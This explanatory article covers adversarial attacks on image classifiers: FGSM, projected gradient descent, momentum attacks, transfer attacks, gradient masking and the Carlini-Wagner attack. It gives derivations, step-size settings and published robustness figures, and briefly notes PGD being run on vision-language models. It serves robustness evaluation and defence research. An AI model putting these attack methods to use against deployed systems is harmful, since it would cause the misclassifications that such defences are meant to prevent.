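# Multi-step adversarial attacks and why defences that resist one-step attacks often fail against them

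## Adversarial examples and the one-step attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The standard case is an image classifier, which takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class, such as 0.9 for "dog" and 0.04 for "cat". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a change too faint for people to notice could turn a network's correct answer into a wrong one that they had chosen. In one set of their pictures, the network classified every altered image as "ostrich". They also coined the term "adversarial example", although the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces similar attacks on linear spam filters back to 2004.

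An adversarial attack is a procedure that searches for a small change to an input that makes a model err. The fastest attacks, called one-step attacks, compute one gradient and move the input once. Stronger, multi-step attacks make tens to thousands of small moves and recompute the gradient after each. Many defences stop one-step attacks but fail against multi-step ones because they distort the gradient near the input without removing the model's errors. Explaining how this can happen requires an exact statement of the attacker's problem and of the assumption behind one-step attacks.

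Random noise rarely causes errors when it is the same size as an adversarial distortion. Szegedy and colleagues attacked a small network that classified handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Adversarial distortions with a standard deviation of 0.063 reduced its accuracy to zero. With random noise at a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits barely readable, the network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial examples are therefore common but hard to find by chance, so random testing is a poor way to look for them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

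### What the attacker may do and know

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack).

The usual limit on an attacker's capability is a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make as measured by some norm. Most papers use one of two norms. The L∞ norm of a change is the largest amount by which any single input value moves. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image in the CIFAR-10 benchmark has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. Each is stored as an integer from 0 to 255 and usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every number by up to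 8 levels. If all of them shift by the full amount, the change has an L2 length of about 1.74. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.74 could instead move, for instance, just four numbers by 0.87 each, which leaves four very visible specks. Because the two norms allow such different changes, accuracy figures measured under one are not comparable with figures measured under the other.

Neither norm describes real attackers well, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. They defend norm limits by arguing that the limits are precise enough to test, and that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

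A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack uses only the model's outputs or adversarial examples made on another model. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A model that is robust to white-box attackers is also robust to black-box ones, but a model that is robust to black-box attackers may still be vulnerable to white-box ones.

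Black-box attacks are possible partly because adversarial examples carry over from one model to another. In a transfer attack, the attacker typically trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it and submits the results to the real target. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between digit classifiers. Examples made on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused errors 20.3% of the time in a network with layers of 100 units, while larger random noise caused none. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) applied the method to commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

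### The attacker's problem

During training, a loss function measures how wrong the classifier is. The common choice is cross-entropy, which for a single image equals the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

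Write x for the image, y for its true class, δ for the change and L for the loss. With an L∞ budget, the attacker's problem is then

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

with the further condition that x + δ is still a valid image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this maximisation the centre of their account. In their scheme it is the inner half of a two-part problem whose outer half is training: find the weights for which the attacker's best result is as small as possible.

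The attacker wants the model to make an error, and the loss is only a proxy for that. With ten classes, the answer is certainly right if the loss is below 0.69, because the true class then has more than half the probability, and certainly wrong if the loss is above 2.30, because the true class then has less than a tenth. Between those values, whether the answer is right depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

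The one-step attack uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is a list with one entry per input value (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image). Each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, produces the whole list in one backward pass through the network.

The gradient does not give the exact maximum. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) points out that finding the best adversarial example for a neural network is NP-hard, so in practice researchers run an attack and use what it finds. Any δ that an attack returns lies within the budget, so the loss it reaches is a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

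Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a given attack. Because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack, and weaker attacks overstate it more. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss measured under an attack the model's "obscurity" to that attack. One defence they tested, which cleaned up ImageNet photographs with a denoising network, scored 75% under the type of attack its designers had used and 0% under a stronger attack with the same budget.

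A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but a failed attack proves nothing until someone has ruled out a fault in the attack itself.

### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, got round the hard maximisation by solving an easier one. They replaced the loss with its first-order approximation, the flat surface that touches it at the clean image. Write g for the gradient at x and n for the number of input values. For small δ,

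L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The first term on the right is fixed, so the attacker need only make the sum as large as possible. An L∞ budget lets each δᵢ take any value from −ε to ε whatever the others do, and the problem falls apart into n tiny ones. Each product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ goes to the end of its range that has the same sign as gᵢ, and there it equals ε|gᵢ|. Doing this for every input value gives

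δ = ε · sign(g),

with a predicted rise in the loss of ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), or ε times the L1 norm of the gradient.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient g once, keeps only the signs, and moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Implementations then clip any pixel that has left the valid range, which slightly weakens the attack wherever a pixel was already fully black or white. Because FGSM ignores the gradient's size, multiplying g by any positive constant leaves the attack unchanged.

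Taking the sign of the gradient g is specific to the L∞ norm. An L2 constraint limits the combined size of the changes to all input values, so the best step under the linear approximation is ε · g/‖g‖₂, which makes the largest changes to the pixels with the steepest slopes. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this version as "Fast Gradient L2".

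A targeted variant reverses the sign. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio pick the class that the model considers least likely for the clean image, y_LL, and lower the loss for that class:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y_LL)).

Lowering this loss raises the probability of y_LL. ImageNet motivated this variant, because that collection of photographs has so many fine-grained classes that an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack makes the model mistake a dog for something like an aeroplane. The variant also never uses the true label, which matters when a model trains on the attack's output, because a network can learn to infer the label from the FGSM pattern.

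### A worked example

Take a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 input values, a budget of ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.0314, and a gradient whose entries have a mean absolute value of 0.01. The linear estimate of the rise in loss is

0.0314 × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96.

Changing one pixel value by the full budget adds only about 0.0003 to the loss, but the total is large because thousands of values change and each change raises the loss. If the model initially gave the true class a probability of 0.90, a rise of 0.96 in the loss cuts that to about 0.34, low enough that another class could have a higher probability.

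Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If all the gradient entries have magnitude 0.01 and each pixel moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, the contributions cancel on average. The typical net change in the linear estimate is about 0.017, about 55 times smaller than the change FGSM produces.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples using a linear model. If its n weights have an average magnitude of m, changing each input by at most ε can shift the output by up to εmn. The L∞ size of this change stays at ε as n grows, but its effect on the output grows in proportion to n. They concluded that roughly linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to produce adversarial examples.

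Their experiments fit that view. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, FGSM produced error rates of 99.9% in a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% in a maxout network (a type of deep network built from piecewise-linear units). The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. The linear view also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. A change raises the loss whenever it points broadly along the gradient, and models trained on the same task tend to learn similar weights, so the same change can cause errors in several of them.

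### When the approximation is exact, and how curvature breaks it

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM is the best possible L∞ attack. The loss depends on the input only through a weighted sum of the pixels, and increases as that sum moves towards the wrong class. Changing each pixel by ε in whichever direction favours the wrong class moves the sum by ε‖w‖₁, where w is the list of weights, and this is the largest shift possible within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25. The attack direction is exact for this model, but the linear estimate of the loss is too low because the loss curves upwards.

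In a deep network the gradient changes from place to place. FGSM reads it once, at the clean image, and then travels the full distance ε on that reading. Adding the second-order term shows what can go wrong:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives and records how fast the gradient turns. In the worked example the FGSM step has a squared length of about 3.0. A downward curvature of only 0.64 along that direction would subtract 0.96 from the loss by the end of the step and cancel the whole predicted gain. Halfway along, the loss would have stood 0.24 above its starting value. FGSM steps straight over that peak and lands back where it began. An attack that took smaller steps would see the slope flatten and could turn towards pixels that still raised the loss.

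Qin and colleagues give a way to bound the damage. They define γ as the largest error of the linear approximation anywhere within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δᵀg|.

No change within the budget can raise the loss by more than ε‖g‖₁ + γ, and, ignoring pixel clipping, FGSM raises it by at least ε‖g‖₁ − γ. FGSM therefore falls short of the true maximum by at most 2γ. This guarantee is useful when γ is near 0.1 but worthless when γ is near 10, and Qin and colleagues measured values of both sizes in networks that differed only in how they were trained.

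Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, show how much curvature can weaken a one-step attack. They attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network with an L∞ budget of 4/255. It kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard multi-step attack. They then trained the same network for a few more rounds on adversarial examples, which sharply reduced the curvature of its loss. After this training, the network kept 61.0% accuracy under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD, so the one-step attack was nearly as effective as the multi-step one.

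Results on ImageNet show the weakness without a theory of curvature. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an undefended Inception v3 network, which classified about 78% of clean images correctly, using one-step and multi-step versions of the least-likely-class method. The table gives the network's accuracy under each attack, with perturbation budgets in pixel levels out of 255.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
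|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Many steps | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Accuracy under the one-step attack rises between ε = 8 and ε = 16. Worst-case accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, because a budget of 16 allows every change that a budget of 8 allows. The rise means that, on at least about 1,100 of the 50,000 test images, the smaller step found an error that the larger step missed.

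Researchers disagree about how to interpret FGSM's success. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that near-linear behaviour around the data makes a network more robust, and they support this with a training method that penalises curvature directly and improves robustness to multi-step attacks. The measurements are consistent with both views, because an undefended network is linear enough for a single step to make most of its answers wrong, but its curvature causes the step to fail on many of the remaining inputs.

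### Built for speed

Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to train models on adversarial examples, which meant generating new ones quickly as the weights changed. FGSM made this practical because it takes only one pass of backpropagation per image. Kurakin and colleagues found that one-step examples transfer between models somewhat better than multi-step ones, which helps an attacker who cannot see the target model's weights.

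Carlini and colleagues write that FGSM "was never intended to be a strong attack" and advise against using it alone to measure robustness, partly because training on weak attacks can leave a network whose local gradient no longer helps find adversarial examples, even though they still exist. FGSM was itself a faster replacement for a multi-step attack. Szegedy and colleagues had found their adversarial examples in 2013 with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that improves its answer over many iterations.

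## Projected gradient descent, step by step

A model with only one input value shows how several short moves can succeed where FGSM's single long one fails. Suppose the attacker may change that value by any δ between −1 and 1, so that ε = 1, and the loss is

L(δ) = 1 − (δ − 0.4)².

The clean input, at δ = 0, has a loss of 0.84. The slope there is +0.8, so FGSM moves the full distance in the positive direction, to δ = 1. The linear estimate of the loss there is 1.64, but the true loss is 0.64, lower than before the attack, because the loss falls after δ = 0.4. Four steps of 0.1, each following the slope at the current point, raise the loss to 0.91, 0.96, 0.99 and finally 1. The slope is then zero, and no other change within the budget gives a higher loss.

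### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, turned FGSM into a multi-step attack by repeating it with a small step size α:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

The Clip operation brings each pixel back to within ε of its original value and inside the valid range of 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108, and a pixel that starts at 3 may end anywhere from 0 to 11. Every step uses these same limits, so the small changes can never add up to more than ε.

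Kurakin and colleagues set α to one pixel level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. This rule of thumb allows enough steps for a pixel to move from its original value to the edge of the budget, with a few to spare, while limiting computation.

"Adversarial examples in the physical world" compared the basic iterative method with FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The iterative method was the stronger attack when the budget ε was below 48 pixel levels. At larger budgets it stopped improving, while FGSM reduced accuracy almost to zero by ε = 128. FGSM's changes at that size are so large that people cannot recognise the pictures either.

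### The PGD algorithm

Mądry and colleagues used the same update but started it from a random point. They identified it with projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimisation under constraints. The name says "descent" because the method descends the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss. For an L∞ budget, the algorithm is:

1. Draw each entry of δ at random between −ε and ε, and clip x + δ to valid pixel values.
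2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add α · sign(g) to δ.
4. Project onto the budget: set any entry of δ above ε to ε, and any entry below −ε to −ε.
5. Clip x + δ to valid pixel values.
6. Go back to instruction 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

The same loop can be used on models other than classifiers. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran PGD on the image input of LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about pictures. Llama was less accurate than LLaVA on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack.

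### What each part contributes

Mądry and colleagues took measurements on CIFAR-10 that help separate the effect of the random start from that of the repeated gradients. They attacked small and wide networks, some with standard training and others trained on PGD examples, using ε = 8/255. One attack makes a small random change and then takes a single FGSM step. The table gives the accuracy they measured.

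| Network | Clean | FGSM (1 gradient) | Random change, then FGSM (1 gradient) | PGD (7 gradients) | PGD (20 gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, standard training | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Wide, standard training | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Small, PGD training | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, PGD training | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

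Most of PGD's strength comes from recomputing the gradient. On the networks with standard training, the random change lowered accuracy by about 8 points, and seven small steps removed nearly all the remaining accuracy. On the PGD-trained networks, the random change made the one-step attack weaker, probably because the loss of such networks is close to linear. A full step from the clean image is then already nearly optimal, and the random change wastes part of the perturbation budget.

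The random start is useful mainly because it allows restarts. The basic iterative method always begins at the clean image, so running it again gives the same result. Suppose the one-dimensional loss above had a second, higher peak at δ = −0.8. An attack that began at δ = 0 would still climb to the peak at 0.4 and stop, but one that began near −0.8 would find the higher peak. A random start also moves the attack away from the clean image, where the gradient may be zero or misleading.

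Each step uses only the signs of the gradient, as in FGSM, so its size is always α, which makes α easier to choose. The projection enforces the budget by moving the image to the nearest permitted point. Without it, 20 steps of 2 levels could shift a pixel by 40 levels, even with a budget of 8.

### The cost in gradients

PGD computes one gradient for every step of every restart. Mądry and colleagues' most compute-intensive test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, ran 100 steps from each of 20 random starts, which required 2,000 gradients per digit. Attacking all 10,000 test digits this way takes 20 million gradients, compared with 10,000 for FGSM.

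The effect of extra steps depends on the model. Going from 7 steps to 20 lowered the accuracy of the small network with standard training by only 0.4 points, but that of the wide PGD-trained network by 4.2 points. An evaluator who chose the number of steps by testing an undefended network would therefore use too few on a robust one. Extra steps also slow adversarial training with PGD, which runs the attack on every batch of training images. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps for this on CIFAR-10.

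### The L2 form and the momentum variant

Under an L2 budget, each PGD step is a short version of the L2 form of FGSM:

δ ← δ + α · g/‖g‖₂,

and if the result is longer than ε, the projection scales it back:

δ ← ε · δ/‖δ‖₂.

If ε = 1 and the change has grown to a length of 1.25, the L2 projection multiplies every entry by 0.8. This preserves the direction of the change, whereas the L∞ projection trims only the entries whose absolute value exceeds ε. Clipping to valid pixel values afterwards cannot lengthen the change, so the image stays within the budget.

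*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) combines ten 10-step runs of L2 PGD, five with α = ε/4 and five with α = ε/10. It also keeps the result of a one-step attack as an eleventh candidate. A multi-step run can miss an error that a single step finds, and the added candidate guards against this with little extra compute.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running total of past gradients, v, to the basic iterative method:

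vₜ₊₁ = μvₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y)/‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁,
xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(vₜ₊₁).

The running total of gradients starts at zero. The decay factor μ sets how much of the total carries over from one step to the next, and μ = 0 gives the basic iterative method. Gradients vary in size between steps, so dividing each one by its L1 norm stops a few large ones from dominating the total. For an L2 budget, the step becomes α · v/‖v‖₂. Dong and colleagues got the best transfer to other models with μ near 1, which weights all past gradients almost equally.

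Momentum carries an attack across small dips and past minor peaks, but it can also carry the attack past the peak the attacker wants. In the one-dimensional example with μ = 1 and steps of 0.1, the total has reached 4 by the time δ reaches 0.4. The attack keeps moving forward until four gradients in the opposite direction cancel that total, and by then δ is 0.8 and the loss has fallen back to 0.84.

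### Choosing the step size

The step size α must be smaller than ε, or the attack cannot reach the interior of the allowed region. With α = ε = 1, the one-dimensional attack moves from 0 to 1, where the slope is reversed, then back to 0, and repeats this forever without coming near 0.4. In many dimensions, an L∞ step of 2ε or more pushes every pixel with a non-zero gradient to one end of its range, so the attack can only move between corners of the region.

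A smaller α also lets the attack finish closer to a peak. Signed steps do not shrink near a peak, so the attack ends up stepping back and forth across it. With α = 0.25, the example alternates between δ = 0.25 and δ = 0.5, with losses of 0.9775 and 0.99.

If α is too small, the attack uses all its steps before it reaches the edge of the budget. Four steps of 0.01 would raise the loss only from 0.84 to 0.87. For an attack that starts at the clean image, α times the number of steps must be at least ε to reach the edge. An attack that starts at random may need up to 2ε, because a pixel can begin at one end of its range when its best value is at the other. For their L2 tests, Mądry and colleagues took 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, so that the attack could reach the edge from any starting point and still move along it.

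Published settings vary widely. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses 20 steps of 0.15ε for most white-box tests, a total of 3ε. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, uses 20 steps of 0.25ε on small classifiers of clothing images. The table compares Durgule's settings with those described above.

| Attack | Start | Step size | Steps | Total range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ε = 16 levels | clean image | ε/16 | 20 | 1.25ε |
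| Dong and colleagues, momentum | clean image | ε/10 | 10 | 1ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | random | ε/30 | 40 | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | random | ε/4 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 testing | random | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε |
| Durgule | random | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε |

Two of the random-start attacks cannot quite move a pixel from one edge of the allowed region to the other. In the 7-step attack on CIFAR-10, a pixel that starts 8 levels below its original value can reach at most 6 levels above it. Later attacks choose the step size automatically.

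### Many starts, similar losses

The loss of a deep network has many peaks within the perturbation budget, and gradient ascent may stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by attacking the same image many times from different random starts. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, they compared a network with standard training to one trained on PGD examples.

They first plotted the loss over 20 runs per image. It rose similarly in each run and levelled off after a small number of steps. They then took five images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random starts per image until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses formed a narrow cluster with no extreme outliers. The histograms used a logarithmic frequency scale, which makes even rare results visible.

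The runs had not all reached the same peak. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region would be, and the angles between the changes were close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The region therefore seems to contain many separate peaks of similar height, in which case one climb does about as well as another.

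This evidence has two weaknesses. The largest test covered only ten images, and it measured loss, while robust accuracy counts errors. If an image's final losses cluster near the point where the model's answer changes, a small difference in loss decides whether the attack succeeds. In Mądry and colleagues' own results, for example, their PGD-trained MNIST network kept 91.8% accuracy under one run of 100 steps and 89.3% under 20 runs, so the additional starts caused errors on about 250 more of the 10,000 digits.

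A loss that levels off is also weak evidence of how robust a model is. Durgule recorded attacks on 3,000 correctly classified images per model and found that the loss stopped rising before the twentieth step. Models trained with different budgets had similar loss curves even though their robust accuracies differed substantially.

### Is PGD the strongest first-order attack?

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this clustering that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, would find significantly higher losses than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist all first-order attacks. They accepted that isolated, much higher peaks might exist, but argued that first-order methods would struggle to find them, since PGD had found none in 100,000 restarts. They compared this with cryptography, where security is guaranteed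 only against attackers with limited computing time.

The conjecture rests on experiments with particular networks, and no theorem supports it. The same team invited others to test it in *MNIST challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). They released a PGD-trained digit classifier and ranked white-box attacks by how far they lowered its accuracy, with ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. Accuracy was 96.36% under FGSM, 92.52% under one run of 100-step PGD, and 89.62% under 50 runs. By August 2021, the best attack had lowered it to 88.00%.

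Almost four years of submissions broke only 162 more of the 10,000 digits than restarted PGD did, which supports the conjecture for this network. The conjecture would look much weaker if the standard were a single PGD run, which the best attack beat by 4.5 points. Some of the attacks that beat restarted PGD were also first-order. One came from *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* (2020), which presents PGD's universality as established even though its own attack lowered accuracy to 88.32%. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, lowered it to 88.25%.

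The results on CIFAR-10 are similar. The August 2018 standings of *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017) show 47.04% accuracy after one run of 20-step PGD, 45.21% after ten runs, and 44.71% under the best attack listed.

Even if the conjecture is right, a network that resists PGD may not resist every attacker. The first version of Mądry and colleagues' paper, in 2017, reported that their MNIST network also resisted L2 attacks, with good accuracy at ε = 4.5. In the 2019 version, they wrote that the network was less robust to L2 attacks than their PGD results had suggested. A decision-based attack, which uses only the model's predicted labels and no gradients, had shown that the network was much more brittle.

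They suspected the network's first layer. Training had left only 3 of its 32 filters active, and each of these compared a pixel's brightness with a threshold. A small change to a pixel well below the threshold leaves the filter's output at zero, so the gradient through that filter is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. This is an example of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients do not help to find them. Gradient masking can make all first-order attacks fail together, which is consistent with the conjecture because the conjecture compares PGD only with other first-order attacks.

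Later tests with restarts gave mixed results. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, *MemLoss* (2025) found that adding steps or restarts lowered robust accuracy only slightly. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tried three random starts per image on vision transformers and on CLIP models, which match pictures to text. The attack's success rate rose on all four datasets. Some rise was to be expected, because the best of three runs cannot do worse than their average. Researchers therefore need to check whether one run is enough for each model they test.

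### Why multi-step examples transferred less well in 2016

Kurakin and colleagues based their 2016 finding that one-step examples transfer better on tests of four ImageNet networks: two separately trained copies of Inception v3, a version of it with a different activation function, and the larger Inception v4. They attacked 1,000 images on one network with ε = 16, kept the examples that fooled it, and counted how many also fooled another. The share was 47–59% for FGSM, 30–46% for the basic iterative method, and 9–15% for the multi-step attack aimed at the least likely class. On the network under attack, however, the least-likely-class method was the most successful and FGSM the least.

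Part of the difference between FGSM and the basic iterative method comes from which images the researchers counted. When they tested the second network on every altered image, including those that had not fooled the first, the error rates were 45–55% for FGSM and 40–51% for the basic iterative method. Counting only the images that fooled the first network probably favours FGSM, the weaker attack, because it tends to succeed on images that are easy to make a network misclassify, and those are likely to be easy on other networks too.

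Kurakin and colleagues suggested that multi-step attacks overfit to the network they attack, but did not test the idea. FGSM uses only the gradient at the clean image, and similar networks may share much of that gradient. Each further gradient step fits the image more closely to the attacked network, and the attack may end at a peak in the loss that exists only for that network.

Dong and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. With Inception v3 as the source, the basic iterative method became less successful against other networks as the number of steps grew from 1 to 10. At ten steps it fooled Inception v4 on 22.8% of images, compared with 28.2% for FGSM. They also attacked three networks at once by averaging their logits (the class scores a network produces before converting them to probabilities), so that the attack could not depend on the peculiarities of just one network.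 Against Inception v3, which they had held out, the basic iterative method's success rate rose from 27–38% with a single source to 72.1% with three. FGSM reached 45.7% with the same three.

Multi-step attacks can also transfer well from a single source network. A ten-step attack with momentum, run on Inception v3, fooled Inception v4 on 48.8% of images. Momentum kept successive steps pointing in similar directions. Dong and colleagues think this helps the attack escape peaks specific to one network. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) found that three attacks that accumulate gradients all transferred better than the basic iterative method.

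Dong and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, which is that steadier steps produce a larger total change. With α = ε/10 and ten steps, a pixel changes by the full ε only if every step moves it in the same direction. FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full ε, so its advantage in transfer may come partly from this larger total change.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, PGD examples transferred better than FGSM examples. Mądry and colleagues made both kinds on a small network with standard training and tested them on a separately trained copy, which had 32.9% accuracy on the FGSM examples and 6.6% on the 7-step PGD examples. The strength of the multi-step attack may matter more here than the similarity of the two networks. The 2016 version of the basic iterative method left its source networks correct on 21–27% of images, whereas PGD left the small CIFAR-10 network correct on about 1%. Similarity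 cannot be the whole reason, because FGSM had the higher transfer rate in 2016 even between the two copies of Inception v3.

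## Attacks that use the Adam optimiser

FGSM and PGD look for the change that raises the loss most within a fixed perturbation budget. An older family of attacks looks instead for the smallest change that causes a chosen error. The best known of these, the Carlini–Wagner attack, uses Adam, an optimiser that engineers mostly use to train networks.

### The L-BFGS attack

For an image x and a chosen wrong class t, Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem

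minimise ‖δ‖₂ such that the model classifies x + δ as t and x + δ is a valid image.

The condition on the model's answer makes this hard. The answer either is t or is not, so it has no useful gradient. They therefore replaced the condition with a penalty:

minimise c · ‖δ‖₂ + L(x + δ, t).

The second term is the cross-entropy loss for the target class. The constant c sets how heavily the objective penalises distance from the original image. The attack fails if c is too large, because the image stays too close to the original, while too small a value changes the image more than necessary. A line search repeats the optimisation with different values of c to find the closest adversarial example. The optimiser, L-BFGS, estimates curvature from recent gradients, and the attack uses a version that accepts upper and lower limits on each pixel.

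This method would find the exact minimum of a convex loss, which has a single valley. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the result is approximate, but the attack succeeded on every image tested. On handwritten digits, the average distortion needed to bring accuracy to zero was 0.058 per pixel for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, and 0.14 for a heavily regularised linear classifier. Each digit image has 784 pixels, so 0.058 per pixel corresponds to an L2 length of about 1.6.

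### The logit-margin loss

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the penalty but changed almost everything around it. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where f is zero or less exactly when the model's answer is t. Here c multiplies the loss, so a large c favours success, the reverse of its effect in the L-BFGS attack. After testing seven candidates for f, they chose one based on the logits Z:

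f(x′) = max(the largest Z(x′)ᵢ with i ≠ t, minus Z(x′)ₜ; −κ).

The first quantity is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. With κ = 0, the setting in the main tests, f stops falling once the two logits are equal, and the optimiser can then lower the objective only by making the change to the input smaller. With κ = 5, f keeps falling until the target's logit leads by 5, so the model misclassifies the resulting adversarial examples more confidently. An untargeted version uses the true class's logit minus the highest other logit.

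The floor makes the attack less sensitive to c. Suppose the margin starts at 8 and falls by 4 for each unit of distance d, so that the model errs at d = 2. With c = 0.5, the sum d² + 0.5(8 − 4d) is smallest at d = 1, where the margin is still 4 and the attack fails. With any c of 1 or more, the minimum is at d = 2. Cross-entropy has no such floor and keeps falling after the model errs. In a two-class model with the same logits and c = 10, using cross-entropy moves the minimum to d = 2.49.

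### Pixel limits and the tanh variable

Adam has no built-in way to keep pixels between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner considered three remedies.

- Projected gradient descent clips the pixels after every step. This can confuse an optimiser that remembers past steps, because clipping moves the image without the optimiser's knowledge.
- Clipped gradient descent puts the clipping inside the objective and leaves the variable itself free. A pixel that overshoots the limit then has zero gradient and may never come back.
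- A change of variables writes each pixel as x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises w, which may take any value.

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the third method gives a valid pixel for every w. A value of w = 0 gives mid-grey, w = 1 gives 0.88 and w = 3 gives 0.998. A drawback is that changing w has little effect on pixels near black or white. At w = 3, a small change in w changes the pixel value by only about 0.005 times that amount.

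The optimiser treats pixel values as continuous, and rounding them to whole numbers can undo a very small adversarial change. When rounding undid an attack, Carlini and Wagner changed one pixel at a time until the attack worked again, and this method never failed.

### Searching for c

Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that produces an adversarial example. They find it by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval of possible values, trying a smaller c after a success and a larger one after a failure. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but it made larger changes than necessary, because a large c makes the first steps move quickly towards the target class without keeping the distance small. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a change within 5% of the best they found with any c, and in 98% of cases it was within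 30%.

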